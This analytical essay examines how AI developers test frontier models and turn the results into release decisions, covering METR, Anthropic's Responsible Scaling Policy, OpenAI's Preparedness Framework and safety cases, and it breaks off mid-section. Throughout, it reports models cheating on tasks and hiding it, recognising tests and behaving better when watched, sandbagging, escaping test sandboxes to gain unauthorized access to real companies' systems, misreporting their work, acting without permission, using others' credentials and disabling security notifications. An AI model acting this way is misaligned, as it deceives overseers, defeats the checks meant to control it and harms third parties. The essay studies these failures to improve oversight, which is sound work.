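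Testers also have to decide which attempts were cheating, and they record any cheating they miss as a legitimate success. METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small change in the instructions could have changed the result.

Defenders of fixed procedures could say that METR should have kept the 11.3-hour figure because it chose the rule before seeing the data, which protects against sham reasoning. The figure also allows a comparison with earlier models. According to Transformer, it puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

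Teachers fail students who cheat out of fairness to the others, but in a test for dangerous abilities, the same rule makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, the more it cheats. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. On that view, 11.3 hours is best read as an uncertain estimate of the minimum, while a safety decision depends on the maximum.

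METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on the model's scores on other tests, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI ability. Neither suggested that the model was far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, since a sudden leap would have been surprising. But the test was partly meant to detect such a leap, and a long-term trend can't show whether one has happened.

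OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR said this had not changed any of its conclusions, but warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even when nobody breaks a rule and the model doesn't cheat. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 96 percent of tests, the observed rate will fall to 0.2 percent, and testers may report a fivefold improvement.

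A test can become less informative over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent data, or obstacles that seem planted to test a particular behaviour. A new generation of models may therefore easily recognise a scenario as artificial even if the previous generation did not.

It is difficult to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. The easiest method is to count how often the model writes that it thinks it is in a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's findings on that model from February 2026. The model wrote this less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A falling count may therefore mean only that models have stopped writing down what they notice.

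Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company also warned that models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

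More recently, OpenAI researchers compared models' behaviour in tests and in comparable real work. Models that often reasoned about how they were being tested or graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in the tests. OpenAI thinks the models' beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain this. For example, a model that thinks a test is a hacking puzzle might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong rates of misbehaviour. However, the comparison relies on monitors to detect misbehaviour in real use, and a model that can hide misbehaviour in a test might also hide it from a monitor.

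A clean result means little unless the tests would have caught a problem, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues. For that reason, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour so clumsily. OpenAI had caught it, which suggested that its methods would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

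Good evaluation results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, through an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026) reports that the model tried to exceed the limits set for it about 85 percent less often than two recent Claude models. All the attempts Anthropic confirmed were minor, and the model had reported them itself. The results would look the same whether the model was honest or had made other attempts that it didn't report and nobody found.

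If testers treat more misbehaviour as bad news and less as suspicious, no score can show that a model is safe, and they need evidence from outside the test. METR wrote that ruling out this kind of evasion would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

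### Tests that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports that the company reviewed its own test records and found three similar cases. In each one, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

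Testers who run a hacking test in a sealed environment assume that the model can't get out. In OpenAI's tests, the strength of containment needed depended on how well the model could break through it, but testers run hacking tests because they don't yet know how well it can. Anthropic's incidents involved test environments connected with outside companies, where the model was assumed to have no route to real systems.

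A score for solving the exercise doesn't show whether the model also reached systems outside it. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old records after another company's disclosure, so any checks it had during the tests missed them. *Declare and Justify* (2024) had argued that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. If the form had stated the assumption that the model cannot reach outside systems, someone would at least have been responsible for checking it.

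Defenders of checklists can fairly attribute part of this to another missing checklist item. Before every run, software can check whether the test machine can reach the internet, and refuse to start if it can. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic later suspended many tests that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to those that still needed it. But an automatic check can only test for known escape routes, and OpenAI's models used one that nobody had known about, so someone has to reassess containment whenever a more capable model arrives.

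Interpreting the incidents also took judgement. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon also had an explanation that blamed the test. A misconfiguration explains how a model could get out, but not why it then entered someone else's systems.

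Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public report on how the company tested the two models and what it decided, raised the estimated risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the incidents, which had given the company information that the scores had not.

### How results become a verdict

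Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

The reasoning is mostly a comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic therefore reached the same verdict and kept the same biological safeguards that it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its staff and advisers had to use judgement at several points along the way:

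- They worded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that CB-2 once referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now refers to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model could plausibly do the first without the second.
- They chose what kind of evidence to rely on. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case rested on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. Automated tests counted for less.
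- They decided which of the model's weaknesses were disqualifying.
- They decided that Opus 5.5 was similar enough to Mythos 5.1 for the verdict to carry over.

The last of these carries the same danger as NASA's O-ring reviews, because a series of modest differences can add up. Anthropic held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and that uncertainty also applies to the verdict on Opus 5.5.

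The next model, Mythos 5.2, came in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

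If nobody says in advance what result would cross a threshold, evaluators can always decide that a result doesn't cross it. Anthropic could reasonably reply that any single number would be arbitrary, and that an expert's account of how the model goes wrong is more informative than a score. But it has named the weaknesses that kept earlier models below CB-2, so even without a number, it could promise to treat a model as CB-2 once those weaknesses disappear, unless someone outside the team agrees that there is a new reason not to.

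A numerical limit doesn't always help much. For AI research, Anthropic reported that its measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development work for a sustained period. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, but he thought it was similar enough to the one Anthropic had assessed that the company could not be confident of being below the limit. With a best estimate so close to 2, the verdict depends on whether Anthropic has to prove that it is below the limit or others have to prove that it is not.

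In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September it said Astra was its first model at that level. OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the Critical level, whereas NASA's managers had put it on showing that Columbia was unsafe.

Applying the phrase "cannot rule out" also requires an unstated judgement. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't set an upper limit on ability, then strictly speaking nobody can rule out any ability. In practice, staff have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

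### Comparing one model with the next

Many decisions only require knowing how dangerous a model is compared with the last one, and fixed tests are very good for making that comparison.

An error that affects two models equally does little harm to a comparison between them. If a test catches only half of all deceptions, a model that deceives users in 4 percent of tasks will score 2 percent, and a successor that does so in 8 percent will score 4 percent. Both scores are too low, but they correctly show that the rate of deception has doubled. If the testers had designed a different test for each model, nobody could tell whether the rise came from the model or from the test.

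When OpenAI discovers a new kind of failure, it often writes a set of tasks with defined criteria and runs them on later models to see whether the failure returns. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that benchmarks (fixed questions with automatic marking) are the only kind of test whose results people can easily compare in numbers over time and between companies. Outsiders can also read sample questions to see what a score means. When Epoch counted, benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

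Companies can also share written tests much more easily than a reviewer's intuition. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings.

The best example of a fixed test changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The company canceled the release in late September. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

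The new model could be seen to be worse than the old one without a theory of how much deception is tolerable. The assessment was genuine because its findings changed the decision, within weeks of the previous launch. A committee relying on its general impression of a more capable model might well have approved it.

The case provides less evidence about whether tests can withstand commercial pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is a bad product, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to drop it. It would be harder to drop a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only in the hands of a few users.

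Fixed tests also catch smaller declines that an overall impression would miss. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best results of any model on Anthropic's main audit of behaviour. Anthropic also reported that, in longer test conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations but better on those about biological weapons. The company still released the model, so in this case the test results informed the decision but did not determine it.

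Comparing a new model with the last one has two weaknesses. Being safer than the last model is only reassuring if the last model was safe enough. And the errors no longer cancel out if the new model recognizes more of the tests. If the test catches half of the old model's deceptions but only a quarter of the new one's, both models in the earlier example score 2 percent, and the doubling disappears. OpenAI found that better scores still went with better behaviour in real use, which suggests that test recognition has not yet made its comparisons unreliable, but OpenAI has to keep checking.

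### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. The document covers tests of how a model tends to respond rather than what it can do, and much of its advice concerns tests that accurately measure the wrong thing.

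One common measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests. As Business Standard explains in its summary, a model that refused every question about suicide would score well, although a person in crisis may need sympathy and help finding support. A tester could run the refusal test perfectly and never discover this problem, because it is in the choice of measure. Anthropic recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

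Anthropic also criticizes single-question tests. In its example, a user who is planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic suggests having another AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time with one message and 24.68 percent over several. For the Claude models, the rates were 2.19 to 3.64 percent with one message and 11.16 to 16.20 percent over several. GPT-5.4 therefore appears about as resistant as the Claude models in single-message tests, but clearly less resistant in longer ones. Conley and Chang (2026) conclude in *Proprietary Problems* that single-message tests may not be a sufficient basis for safety decisions.

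Gradual persuasion may not explain the whole increase, because an attacker may gain a good deal just by having more tries. Ten independent tries, each with a 2.74 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 24 percent of the time. Either way, the longer test is closer to what a determined person would do.

Other recommendations are easier to put in a checklist. Ryan lists three that Anthropic considers priorities: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. Checking the graders matters because developers increasingly use AI models to mark other models' answers, and a grader may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

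The post gives advice drawn from Anthropic's experience but doesn't show that tests built this way predict harm better, and the company would be using them to grade its own models. A week earlier, in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposed a simpler method, borrowed from the way scientists discuss each other's papers, in which readers ask what the testers measured and what claims that supports. METR's data on GPT-5.6 Sol supports the claim that the model cheats a great deal, but offers little support for any claim about how long a task it can do.

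### What to run by rote

The steps that people can safely run by rote are mostly those that produce the results, while the steps that say what the results mean need fresh attention with each model:

| Run by rote | Review for each model |
|---|---|
| Run the same tasks, with the same settings, on the version due for release | Do the tasks still represent the danger? |
| Count cheating by a rule chosen in advance, and report the other counts as well | What does the cheating reveal about the model? |
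| Compare every score with the previous model's and flag any decline | Was the previous model safe enough to serve as a yardstick? |
| Block the test if the machine can reach the internet | How might a more capable model get out anyway? |
| Compare a sample of the AI grader's marks with human marks | What would a good answer have been? |
| Record every sign that the model recognized a test | Would it have behaved differently if it hadn't? |

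A rote step can also help identify when a review is urgent. A protocol could require testers to stop and call in a specialist whenever different counting methods give results more than a factor of two apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure was at least 24 times the lowest, so someone with no knowledge of software could have spotted the problem.

The review also has to produce new tests. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors. These agents vary the tasks and adapt their approach to find ways to make a model misbehave, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. When an audit exposes a gap, staff confirm the finding and write a fixed test for it. This process resembles the loop that Hale and Borys proposed for maintaining safety rules. Like theirs, it never finishes, because each new test becomes outdated as models improve.

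Monitoring real use reveals failures that test writers are unlikely to imagine. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off. Staff can now write a test for this failure, but someone first had to read the record and see that it mattered.

All this takes time, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a team will have time for the questions in the right-hand column only if it automates most of the work in the left-hand column.

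## Whether AI developers should bind themselves to rules or rely on argued judgement

A developer mostly relies on its own employees to answer the questions that need fresh attention with each model. They know the model best, but a frank answer could cost their company months of sales. The developer can respond to that pressure by promising in advance what it will do if a test goes badly, which leaves its staff less to decide. Or it can let them judge each case and require them to publish their reasons.

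Anthropic began with promises and moved towards publishing its reasons in 2026. OpenAI has kept its thresholds but says it wants to add safety cases. Both companies now let outsiders see some of the evidence.

### Promises with a trigger

If-then commitments are the clearest example of a promise made in advance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked on the idea with METR in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy based on it, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. In an early comparison of three such policies, METR found conditions for halting work if safeguards fell short, and plans to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

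Karnofsky argued for these promises, which take effect only when a model reaches a stated ability, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thought that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. Such promises, he argued, let a company prepare without slowing down unnecessarily.

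The trigger also makes it easier for people who disagree about AI to accept the same promise. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help make a weapon expects the promise never to take effect, while someone who fears this will happen next year gets a safeguard in time. But a promise that is easy to make is weak evidence of what the company will do once keeping it requires sacrifices.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if a model seemed to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause as if they had promised to. This assumes that people in 2020 would have chosen sensible triggers, although they knew little about what such behaviour would look like or how much harm it would do. The essay is more convincing as a warning that standards can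 drift, because whoever writes the next trigger is already used to what the last model did, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings.

### What Anthropic dropped and kept

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier versions for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The main changes were these:

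| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied it would pause | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | No such commitment, and a single, higher threshold |
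| Public reporting | System cards for new models | Risk Reports every three to six months as well |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of specific goals |

The higher threshold for AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its categories, without explaining why.

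It did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Whatever its competitors do, it still promises to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including filters on dangerous requests and security for the model. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

A Risk Report must estimate the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to go ahead. It must also cover models used only internally if they add significant risk. If the decision depends partly on Anthropic adding little to the danger from other companies, its board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the published report.

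The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that these goals are not hard commitments, but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. The policy's first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which made every promise in the policy depend on what other companies did.

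### Why a costly threshold is hard to report

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. When it came out, he said that a large voluntary pause had never been a main goal of these policies. He had wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to help people agree about the risks.

Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well when its demands were hard but achievable. For example, Anthropic had promised to make its models resist attempts to extract help with weapons. Keeping that promise required researchers, engineers and customer-facing staff to cooperate, although they had different managers and priorities. A public goal backed by leadership made it harder for any of them to put the work off, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would have achieved less without it.

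The next level of safeguards seemed to require protecting models from theft by governments. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could manage this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model needed those safeguards could do the company enormous damage. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

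Such pressure can make a verdict of "not crossed" less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If declaring this has little consequence for the company, reviewers report 90 percent of the models that have crossed and wrongly report 10 percent of those that haven't. After a verdict of "not crossed", there is still a 4.5 percent chance that the model has crossed. If a declaration would halt the company for a year, reviewers might report only 50 percent of the models that have crossed and 2 percent of the others. The chance that the model has crossed despite the same verdict would then be about 18 percent.

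The rule that gives better information may not be the safer one. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have crossed the threshold. The harsh rule stops 150 of them even with the reviewers under pressure. The gentler rule identifies 270, but the company can then release any of them. The company would have to hold back at least 150 of the 270, or about 56 percent, to stop as many dangerous models as the harsh rule does. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how often companies hold back models they have found to be dangerous when they haven't promised to.

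Karnofsky also thought the old policy had assumed a clearer line between safe and dangerous models than anyone could find. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years unable to show either. If it paused during that time, Karnofsky expected others to see a false alarm and carry on.

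Karnofsky was particularly doubtful about one company pausing alone. Suppose five developers each add an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If one stops, the total falls only to about 7.8 percent, and the drop is smaller if the others speed up to take its customers. Each developer can therefore argue that stopping alone would achieve little, and if all five accept the argument, the risk stays at 9.6 percent. Karnofsky doesn't think companies could solve the problem of the race by cooperating, because he thinks some would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

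Much of this is testimony from an employee defending a decision he had pushed for. But his account of the pressure goes somewhat against his employer's interest, since it implies that readers should have trusted the employer's earlier verdicts less. It also fits Schauer's argument about rules. When a rule forbids exceptions, people may still want to avoid its consequences, so under pressure they may dispute whether its trigger has been met.

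### A rule that its author can rewrite

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that a company that can drop the promise at that point hasn't bound itself to anything. By Schauer's test, a policy that lasts only until the company finds it unreasonable is closer to advice than to a rule.

Karnofsky answers that rewriting the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. He wants revisions to face some resistance, but thinks people should judge them by whether they improve the policy. That standard is reasonable for outsiders who can see the evidence, but in this case most of the evidence and the people who judged it were inside Anthropic.

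A year's delay would stop a manager from waiving a threshold the week before a launch, but it gives little protection against leaders who foresee a burdensome threshold and start rewriting it early enough. Anthropic did roughly this, for reasons it considered good.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more favourable as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options:

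- It could keep the promise and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a motive to argue that it was adding little risk.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and report more.

They preferred the last, but still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny, and perhaps the attention of regulators, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release will probably draw less. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the reports, and that Anthropic would still be setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

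Williams and Freund's preference is sound if the company was never going to keep its promise to pause. If there was even a modest chance that it would, giving up the promise was a loss, and nobody outside the company can estimate that chance well. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, which partly explains why losing the promise troubled them less than it troubled others.

Events since February offer a little evidence. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour. This is the kind of frankness Karnofsky hoped for, but the incidents were already public and the new estimate did not stop a release. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the decision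 was unrelated to any safety incident. So a company that hasn't promised to pause can still slow down, although six weeks is much easier to accept than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

The policy has also kept changing, and version 3.3, for example, reworded the CB-2 threshold. Karnofsky asks outsiders to judge such revisions on their merits, which they can do only if the company publishes how its current models would have fared under both wordings.

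### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has revised its policy too, though it has kept more of the original structure. OpenAI (2025) described the first version in a report on its voluntary commitments. Staff combined threat modelling, testing and outside reviews, and rated each category of risk on a scorecard. The categories included weapons, hacking, persuasion and "unknown unknowns".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is an if-then commitment, but "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of the company's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework has an exception.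 OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 tested this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's controls: its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it improved its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

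Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had met the Critical threshold. This is a counterexample to Karnofsky's worry, because OpenAI reported a burdensome result that it could have gone on disputing. But the declaration required only stronger safeguards, which the company believed it had, rather than a pause of several years, and the release began two days later. That fits his view that people report a crossed threshold more readily when they can meet its requirements. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model crossed a threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards.

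The pause also doesn't show whether the threshold made the difference. OpenAI might have stopped because of the Hugging Face attack even without a framework, or because of the threshold even without the attack. OpenAI was also reorganizing the staff who assess severe risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

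OpenAI said in August that it was preparing another version of the framework, but it does not appear to have published one by the end of November. Instead, it has described its new practices in separate posts. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

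The guidelines themselves look much more like a checklist. The Indian Express lists several of them:

- Store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the software that grades it, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise its thoughts.
- Track how often the model recognizes tests, and set a level at which the run must stop.
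- Attack the test environment with partly trained versions of the model to find ways out.
- Monitor the run live, with an alert that calls someone and pauses the run automatically.

Staff could follow the first two by rote. The third is an if-then commitment, and the fourth is limited by the attackers' skill. None of the five amounts to an argument that training is safe, but a good argument would need evidence from all of them. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

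OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. In research, staff mainly rely on isolated environments to contain the model. For internal use they test its alignment and monitor it closely, and for public release they add protection against misuse by customers. The safeguards start before public release because a model can do harm before anyone buys it, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. A review at each stage is an improvement if reviewers can hold a model back, but if the same leaders can overrule them each time, the company could repeat the same mistake at every stage.

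### Whether safety cases would do better

Supporters of safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues, think developers should do more than report that they followed a procedure. In *Safety Cases*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help decision makers and support the pledges made in Seoul, though they leave open research questions about how to write such cases.

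In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described what a safety case might contain. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even without them. For very advanced systems, people might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust. Clymer and colleagues suggest that someone should also write a case that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers hear both sides.

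Unlike a list, a safety case lets a reader see which claim everything depends on. It also shows how much harder the claims have become to defend. To argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, a developer needs an upper limit on what it can do, but tests mostly provide a lower limit. To argue that its controls are sufficient, the developer has to explain why the next model won't find an unknown way out, as OpenAI's did. To argue that a model behaves well, the developer has to account for models that recognize tests. A developer can't write an honest safety case without addressing these problems, but it could tick a box marked "controls tested" without considering them.

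Developers may not write honest safety cases. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that companies probably won't be able to show that the risk is very low if powerful AI arrives within a few years. He also doubted that this would make them stop development. If he is right, asking for a rigorous case could produce a weak one with a confident title, and take staff time away from easier measures that reduce the risk somewhat.

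This is mainly an objection to relying on companies to hold themselves to the standard, and doesn't show that the standard is wrong. A regulator that could refuse permission would change the incentives. But the objection is a strong reason to want a document that can end with an unwelcome conclusion. A safety case exists to argue that a system is safe enough, so an author who concludes otherwise has failed at the task, whereas a Risk Report is supposed to give the level of risk, whatever it is. Haddon-Cave made a similar point about the Nimrod when he proposed the name "Risk Cases".

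Calling a safety case a risk report helps only if the reader can act on a bad conclusion. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report that describes high risk and release the model anyway, while a regulator that rejected a safety case could block the release. But that power also gives the developer a reason to argue persuasively rather than frankly. Clymer and colleagues' opposing case is one way to address this, because it gives the job of looking for danger to someone who doesn't lose by finding it.

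Feakins and colleagues, who work on safe AI systems and law at the University of York, draw on industries that have long used safety cases, and they criticize AI developers for starting theirs too late. An engineer who begins the case while designing an aircraft can move a pipe if the argument for its safety fails. A team that begins after training a model can add filters and monitoring, but it can't easily change what the model has learned. By then the company has also spent a great deal of money on the model, so the pressure to find an argument that works is greatest when the team has the fewest ways to fix it.

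Buhl and colleagues would accept much of this, since they include design and training in development. The criticism applies more to what companies have done than to what researchers have proposed. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address it by calling for documents before a training run continues. OpenAI also plans to make its AI auditors a core source of evidence for its safety cases, and that evidence can arrive while staff can still change the training.

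### Scoring the frameworks

People outside the companies can at least compare the policies. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and how they govern the process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

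Nearly all the companies failed to say in numbers how much risk they would accept, to set thresholds for pausing development, or to look systematically for unknown risks. These are serious gaps. The 52 percent figure shows how much companies could improve by copying one another, and a company would struggle to call a practice unrealistic when a competitor had already promised to follow it.

But the scores measure only documents, so two companies with the same text would get the same score even if one of them never followed it. A company could raise its score quickly by adding paragraphs. The scores could also penalise frankness, since a developer that removed a promise to pause because it did not expect to keep it would score lower than one that left the promise in with no more intention of keeping it.

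Total scores also don't show which criteria a framework meets. Suppose one framework meets 20 of the 65 criteria, including a firm limit on acceptable risk, and another meets 23 without one. The second scores higher, at 35 percent to 31 percent, although many people would rather rely on the first. Dawes's conclusion that equal weights usually work well applied to predicting outcomes from measures related to those outcomes. Nobody has shown that any of these criteria predicts which companies will avoid disasters.

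Karnofsky now hopes that outsiders will compare the Risk Reports and Roadmaps themselves instead of the policies that require them. This is a better comparison because a good analysis is harder to fake than a good promise. But it takes far more work and will reveal little about evidence that the companies leave out.

### Outsiders inside the company

Assessors who work inside a developer might see some of that evidence. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to a White House accord in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

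Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* goes through the terms:

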